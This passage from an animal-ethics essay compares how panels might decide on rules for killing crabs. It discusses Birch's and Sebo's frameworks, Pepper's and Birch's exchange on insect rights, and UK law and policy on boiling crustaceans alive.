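Suppose the panel rejects an option only when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. All three members prefer stunning to having no rule, so they reject having no rule. But each of the other options is somebody's favourite, so they can't reject any of those. If they stop there, cooks will go on boiling crabs alive, although every member thinks stunning would be better.

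Majority voting does produce a decision. If the panel compares the options in pairs, a ban on live sale beats stunning by two votes to one, because the scientist and the advocate both prefer it. It also beats a ban on fishing by two to one, with the votes of the owner and the scientist, and it beats having no rule. The owner may resent the result, since he ranks a ban on live sale below the existing practice.

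A philosopher who thinks crabs have no moral status now joins the group. He wants no rule, and otherwise prefers whichever rule restricts people least, so he ranks stunning second, a ban on live sale third and a ban on fishing last. Unanimity no longer rules out any option, because having no rule is now someone's favourite too. In a majority vote, stunning and a ban on live sale tie at two votes each. Stunning still beats having no rule by three to one, while a ban on live sale only ties with it, so a tie-break that counted those votes would favour stunning. The philosopher can therefore weaken the new rule by voting, but he can prevent one only if the decision must be unanimous.

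The difference is larger on a panel of 150. Suppose 60 members agree with the owner, 45 with the scientist, 40 with the advocate and five with the philosopher. A ban on live sale then beats stunning by 85 votes to 65, and also beats the other two options. Under unanimity, any one of the philosopher's five supporters could still stop the panel from rejecting the existing practice.

So a group that requires unanimity has to be more selective about the views it admits than a group that votes. Birch admits a very wide range of views, and his shared principles have to suit everyone who holds them. But his citizens' panels can then choose a policy by majority vote, which the philosopher can't veto.

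Voting can fail too. Suppose the panel has already rejected having no rule, and two members change their minds. The scientist now trusts cooks so little that she would rather end fishing than rely on them to stun crabs. The advocate still wants to end fishing, but now ranks stunning above a ban on live sale because she thinks the ban would hide the killing from the people who eat crab. With the original three members, stunning now beats a ban on live sale, a ban on live sale beats a ban on fishing, and a ban on fishing beats stunning, each by two votes to one, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the winner. A panel can address this by agreeing on a tie-breaking rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, which is a matter of procedure and has little to do with moral status.

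### A veto and a lowest common denominator

According to Sebo, Adenitire raised the worry at the launch of Birch's book in November 2024 that a veto could slow moral progress. The philosopher in the example has such a veto when the panel requires unanimity.

The minimal standard of protection that Adenitire fears in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* could result even if no one blocks anything. Suppose the original three panel members agree to adopt whatever they all prefer to the existing practice. The scientist and the advocate prefer all three new rules to having none, but the owner prefers only stunning, so the panel adopts only stunning, and the member who wants the least change sets the standard for everyone. The example also supports Adenitire's point about admitting views that deny animals moral status. With the philosopher on the panel, there is no new rule that all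 the members prefer to the existing practice.

Majority votes on Birch's panels avoid most of this, but existing practice can also influence his framework in other ways. One reasonable view can be enough to make an activity defensible, so Framework Principle 1 alone will rarely be grounds for condemning a whole industry. Birch's concern for consistency can have a similar effect. Sebo notes Birch's suggestion that, since we accept farming mammals and birds under certain welfare standards, perhaps we should accept farming other sentience candidates under equivalent ones. Birch makes a similar comparison between research on animals and research on clusters of human brain cells. If the way we treat chickens is a mistake, this reasoning could lead us to repeat it with lobsters. An advocate could also use consistency to argue that what we now know about lobsters should make us reconsider how we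 treat chickens.

Birch sometimes recommends changing existing practice. He would ban octopus farming because such intelligent, sensitive animals are so hard to farm humanely, although it is easier to ban an industry that hardly exists yet than one that people already depend on. For lobsters, he recommends reforms such as stunning before slaughter. Sebo can't always tell whether Birch intends these reforms as steps towards something more ambitious or as the final goal. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that Birch's and Sebo's arguments, taken at face value, support radical change, but that each pulls back to a more modest conclusion.

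Adenitire proposes starting from animals' rights instead, which he says would protect animals more robustly but is less likely to be adopted. Suppose a law requiring stunning has a 50 percent chance of passing and would spare 95 in every 100 crabs from being boiled conscious, while a law giving crabs a right to life has a 5 percent chance and would spare them all. On average, the first would spare about 47 crabs in every 100 and the second only five. This is a fairly good reason for a minister to propose stunning this year, but a weaker reason for everyone else to stop arguing for rights, because a law's chances depend partly on which arguments people have heard. The figures also leave out the added benefit of keeping crabs alive.

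### Pepper and Birch on the rights of insects

Anyone who takes a rights-based approach has to specify how far the rights extend. Birch considers this question for insects in a 2026 article, "Ethics for a Large Sentient World", drawing on Gandhi's thinking about non-violence. On the view he explores, insects have a right not to be harmed, but people may harm them when a duty of care requires it, such as a duty to protect their dependants' health, as long as they are sincerely trying to live non-violently.

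The philosopher Angie Pepper argues in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026) that insects should have stronger rights than this. Birch had argued that if insects had a robust right not to be harmed, people would have to give up insecticide-treated malaria nets and crop insecticides. Pepper replies that even robust rights can conflict. For example, you might have to take someone's car without permission to get a dying person to hospital. The owner still has a right to the car, but you may infringe it in this case. Similarly, she thinks people may sometimes infringe insects' rights to protect vital human interests such as health and food, but not because they dislike the buzzing or want a tidier garden.

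What someone owes after harming another can depend on whether they justifiably infringed a right or acted within an exception to it. Pepper imagines that you endanger her life through no fault of your own, and that she can save herself only by paralysing you. If your right has an exception for such cases, she has not wronged you and owes you nothing, not even an apology. Pepper finds this implausible. She thinks you still had the right and that she wronged you, even if she was justified. Applied to insects, her view implies that people who spray crops owe it to the insects to look for alternatives. People also create some of the conflicts themselves. For example, they treat dogs with insecticides for fleas partly because they keep dogs in their homes.

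Pepper also thinks it is dangerous to let duties of care cancel rights. Birch had written that the number of insects makes no difference once an exception applies. Pepper objects that a parent could then kill a million children to save her own child, since she has a duty of care only to her own. Pepper adds that people would lose protection if nobody had a special duty to care for them, as might happen to orphans or anyone others shun.

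In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) answers that Pepper has misunderstood his objection to robust rights. He agrees that vital interests can conflict, but argues that a single insect hardly ever threatens anyone's. One aphid does almost no damage to a harvest, and people spray because there are so many of them. He thinks that if we may kill an individual to control a large number of minor risks, we are no longer treating it as having a robust right to life. He compares this with killing every dog in an area because the dogs as a group pose an unacceptable risk of rabies, which Gandhi appears to have supported in 1926. Someone who believed that each dog had a robust right to life would have to show that the risk from each particular dog justified killing it.

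This is a good objection to spraying crops. Pepper could respond with points she mentions elsewhere in her commentary, for example that death may harm an insect less than it harms a more complex animal, or that an insect's suffering may be less bad. A small risk to a person might then outweigh an insect's claim. But the weaker that claim becomes, the less it resembles the rights that protect people, and Birch could fairly ask in what sense it is still robust.

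Birch's answer about the million children is less convincing. He says that someone committed to non-violence must look for a peaceful way out of every conflict, and that with other humans there are so many that we are unlikely to run out. That may well be true, but Pepper's example is about what the parent may do if she has run out. Birch is less sure that the same reasoning justifies killing animals. He thinks Gandhi gave up too quickly on peaceful ways of dealing with stray dogs, which many Indian cities now catch, neuter, vaccinate and release.

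Even if Birch is right that insects can't have a robust right to life, crabs still could, because the objection about aphids doesn't apply to them. People boil crabs because they like eating them or make a living by selling them, not because a large population of crabs threatens anyone's health. Someone with plenty of other food could hardly claim that a taste for crab was a vital interest, so a robust right to life would protect most crabs from most diners. A fishing family with no other income would have a better claim.

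Birch can still decline to base the law on such a right, because many people in the zone of reasonable disagreement would reject it. He mentions in his reply to Pepper that he is vegan, so his own practice differs from what his method leads him to propose. His proposals for lobsters are not a statement of how he thinks people should ideally treat them.

Rights wouldn't end indecision either. Pepper says that conflicts between rights force us to make hard choices, and a minister who accepted that both farmers and aphids had rights would still have to decide how much spraying to allow. But on Pepper's view, if the minister allowed spraying, she would owe the insects a continuing search for alternatives, so she couldn't treat the matter as closed.

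### A duty to decide, and to decide again

Birch's Framework Principle 2 requires people to reach a decision, so a panel that discussed crabs indefinitely would violate it. In principle, this answers the objection that a panel might never decide, but Framework Principle 2 sets no deadline. A group could also comply with it fully and change nothing, as the example of the dust mites showed.

Regular review is supposed to make such a conclusion temporary. If a panel decides to do nothing about crabs because the evidence is weak, under Framework Principle 3 it should reconsider when the evidence improves. But that review may never happen unless someone notices the improvement and has the authority to reopen the question.

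In his reply to Pepper and other commentators, Birch also points out that people who defend existing practice by calling the alternatives impractical are assuming that some reasons can outweigh the duty to reduce harm. He thinks they should state those reasons. This would help a panel whose members defend live boiling only because it is normal. If the restaurant owner called a ban on live sale unrealistic, he would have to say what he would lose, and the others could ask whether that loss outweighed the suffering.

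Sebo describes both books as aiming for gradual reforms that people can achieve and sustain, and that "build momentum" for further reforms. A stunning law might build momentum if cooks who had to stun crabs came to see them as animals that can suffer. But the law might also make further reform harder. A restaurant that has paid for a stunning machine has a new reason to oppose a ban on live sale, and customers may feel the problem has been solved. Sebo doesn't offer evidence that one effect is usually stronger than the other.

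Sebo also suggests that he and Birch may be doing different jobs. His book describes where society should be heading, which for him includes an eventual end to industrial animal farming, while Birch's concentrates on what governments could do next. Sebo says that if he were advising a government on its animal welfare laws today, he too would set aside plants, microbes and current AI systems. These different purposes explain much of the contrast between the books, and also how someone can support stunning without believing that it is enough. But the division of labour works only if the people making near-term policy know about the long-term aim and leave room for it. Sebo is unsure whether Birch's lobster reforms are steps towards a larger goal or ends in themselves, which suggests that a minister reading Birch's book could easily miss the long-term aim.

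### Recognition without consequences

British law after the 2021 review lets us see how some of this works in practice. It is only a partial test, because the government adopted the review's scientific conclusion but not the rest of Birch's later framework.

In November 2021, UK ministers extended their animal sentience bill to crabs, lobsters and octopuses. The change was meant to ensure that officials considered these animals' welfare in later decisions, according to the fuller version of the government's announcement quoted in TRT World's *Lobsters, octopi, crabs recognised as ‘sentient beings’ by UK bill*. But the government also assured the industry, in *Lobsters, octopus and crabs recognised as sentient beings*, that there would be "no direct impact on shellfish catching or in restaurant kitchens".

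The bill became law on 28 April 2022 (UK Parliament, *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament*, 2022). According to the website of the politician Sarah Dines, the Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee to advise the government on how its decisions should take account of animal welfare, and gave ministers the power to extend the Act to other invertebrates if the evidence supports it.

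Besides recognition, the review by Birch and his colleagues recommended banning live boiling and the sale of live crabs and lobsters to people who aren't trained to handle them, according to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*. These bans are close to two of the options in the invented example, but the Act included neither.

### An old rule about avoidable pain

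The next development came from existing regulations in England and Wales, which forbid anyone killing an animal to cause "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering" and require them to have the knowledge and skill to do it humanely. *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), an information sheet from the industry's trade body, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, quotes the 2015 English rule and accepts that the law seems to apply to crabs and lobsters.

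The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, built its argument on this rule, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) sets out the Welsh version of the argument. The 2022 Act recognises that crabs and lobsters are sentient, so boiling them alive can cause pain. Boiling can take several minutes. A competent person can kill a lobster in no more than ten seconds by splitting its whole body lengthwise, or kill a crab by spiking it in two places, and electrical stunning devices also exist. Cooks can therefore avoid causing most of this pain, and the regulations already forbid causing avoidable pain. If the argument is sound, live boiling is already illegal and Parliament doesn't need to pass a new law.

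Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that the foundation put the same argument to Defra, the environment department in London, and made clear it would go to court if necessary. In December 2025 Defra published an animal welfare strategy for England. The strategy promised guidance on which ways of killing crabs and lobsters comply with the existing rules, and said the guidance would make clear that live boiling is not acceptable.

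The strategy contained no ban and no timetable for one, although some news outlets reported a ban, including Semafor in *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025). According to The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, a prohibition would need further legislation before anyone could enforce it. That conflicts with the foundation's view that the existing rules are enough. Until a court decides or the guidance appears, a restaurant owner who reads both has good reason to be unsure whether he is breaking the law.

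Wales followed in the summer of 2026, after the foundation sent a letter supported by 42 organisations and legal experts. The Welsh Government replied that it did not consider boiling animals alive an acceptable method of slaughter, as Abby Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*. Ministers have also asked the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British governments, for an opinion on how the industry treats these animals from capture onwards.

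Both governments have therefore reached a view on live boiling, but many cooks have not changed what they do. In August 2026 the Welsh politician Mike Hedges wrote in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that restaurants were still dropping conscious lobsters into boiling water while officials worked on the guidance. He welcomed the committee's wider review but feared it would become a reason for delay. His fear seems justified. A committee could usefully study the open questions about how to catch and transport crabs, but nobody needs the answers to tell cooks not to boil crabs alive.

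### Who was holding things up?

There is little sign of a group of reasonable people refusing to agree, which we would expect to find if the search for consensus were to blame for the delay. Restaurant Online cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80 percent of the British public said it was unacceptable to boil these animals alive if they feel pain. Because of that condition, even people who doubt that crabs feel pain could say yes, which makes this the kind of agreement Birch hopes for.

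The largest businesses would have little to lose either. The Shellfish Association says that all the major British processors already use electrical stunning equipment and that the main supermarkets stopped selling live crustaceans many years ago. It expects the guidance to affect mainly small fishmongers, restaurants and caterers. Plant Based News, which campaigns for vegan food, says live boiling is still the most common way of killing these animals in Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the association's account. Neither organisation gives figures to support its claim, and both have an interest in the answer.

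The association also complains that Defra decided the main aims of the guidance before consulting the industry. The association had to insist on an assessment of the costs, and still hadn't seen the result when it published its information sheet. Small fishmongers could have put their case to one of Birch's panels, along with people speaking for the crabs, but Defra didn't hold one. The slow progress happened without a panel, so it can't be evidence that panels are indecisive.

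The record suggests that a duty to consider animals may not be enough. Ministers accepted such a duty in 2022, but took more than three years to promise to tell cooks to stop boiling crabs alive. The foundation got that promise by pointing to a rule that bound the cooks themselves and threatening to go to court over it.

This complicates Adenitire's objection. The rule on avoidable pain is about as minimal as a protection for animals can be, and much closer to Birch's ban on gratuitous suffering than to a right to life. It lets people kill any number of crabs if they do it quickly. Yet it did more for crabs than official recognition of their sentience had done on its own. A weak standard that people can enforce in court may protect animals better than a more ambitious one that only requires ministers to consider the issue.

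Sebo's hope that small reforms lead to larger ones also gets some support. The government said in 2021 that recognition would have no direct effect on kitchens, but four years later the foundation was using it to argue that cooks were breaking the law. The reform had this effect only because a charity noticed what followed from it and was willing to sue.

There are also signs that the guidance will be limited to what all parties can accept. The Shellfish Association believes it will cover only the larger crustaceans killed on land, and leave out prawns and shrimps. If so, it will place few or no demands on the people who kill the most animals. By the association's account, New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway have nationwide rules on crustacean welfare, so Britain wouldn't have been acting alone if it had moved sooner. The United States and the European Union have no such rules.

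### Nobody's job to ask about insects

Recognition has also left the rest of the law inconsistent. According to Walter Veit's *Open Letter to the UK Government* (2026), the law on animal experiments covers octopuses, squid and cuttlefish but not crabs and lobsters, while the rules on killing do cover crabs and lobsters. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 still covers none of them, despite the 2021 team's advice. The government's own Animal Sentience Committee pointed out these inconsistencies in January 2026.

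Veit and 125 other academics and professionals published the letter in November 2026. They ask ministers to bring the older laws into line with the 2022 Act and to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of an animal's legal status. Ministers can already add animals to the Act, but they have no standing process for when to consider it. The signatories are particularly concerned about insects, which farmers now raise for food and animal feed.

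In Britain, the evidence on insects has been growing, and ministers have the power to act on it. Framework Principle 3 would require someone to ask whether they should, but nobody has that job. Crabs and octopuses were reviewed only after welfare organisations objected to a bill.
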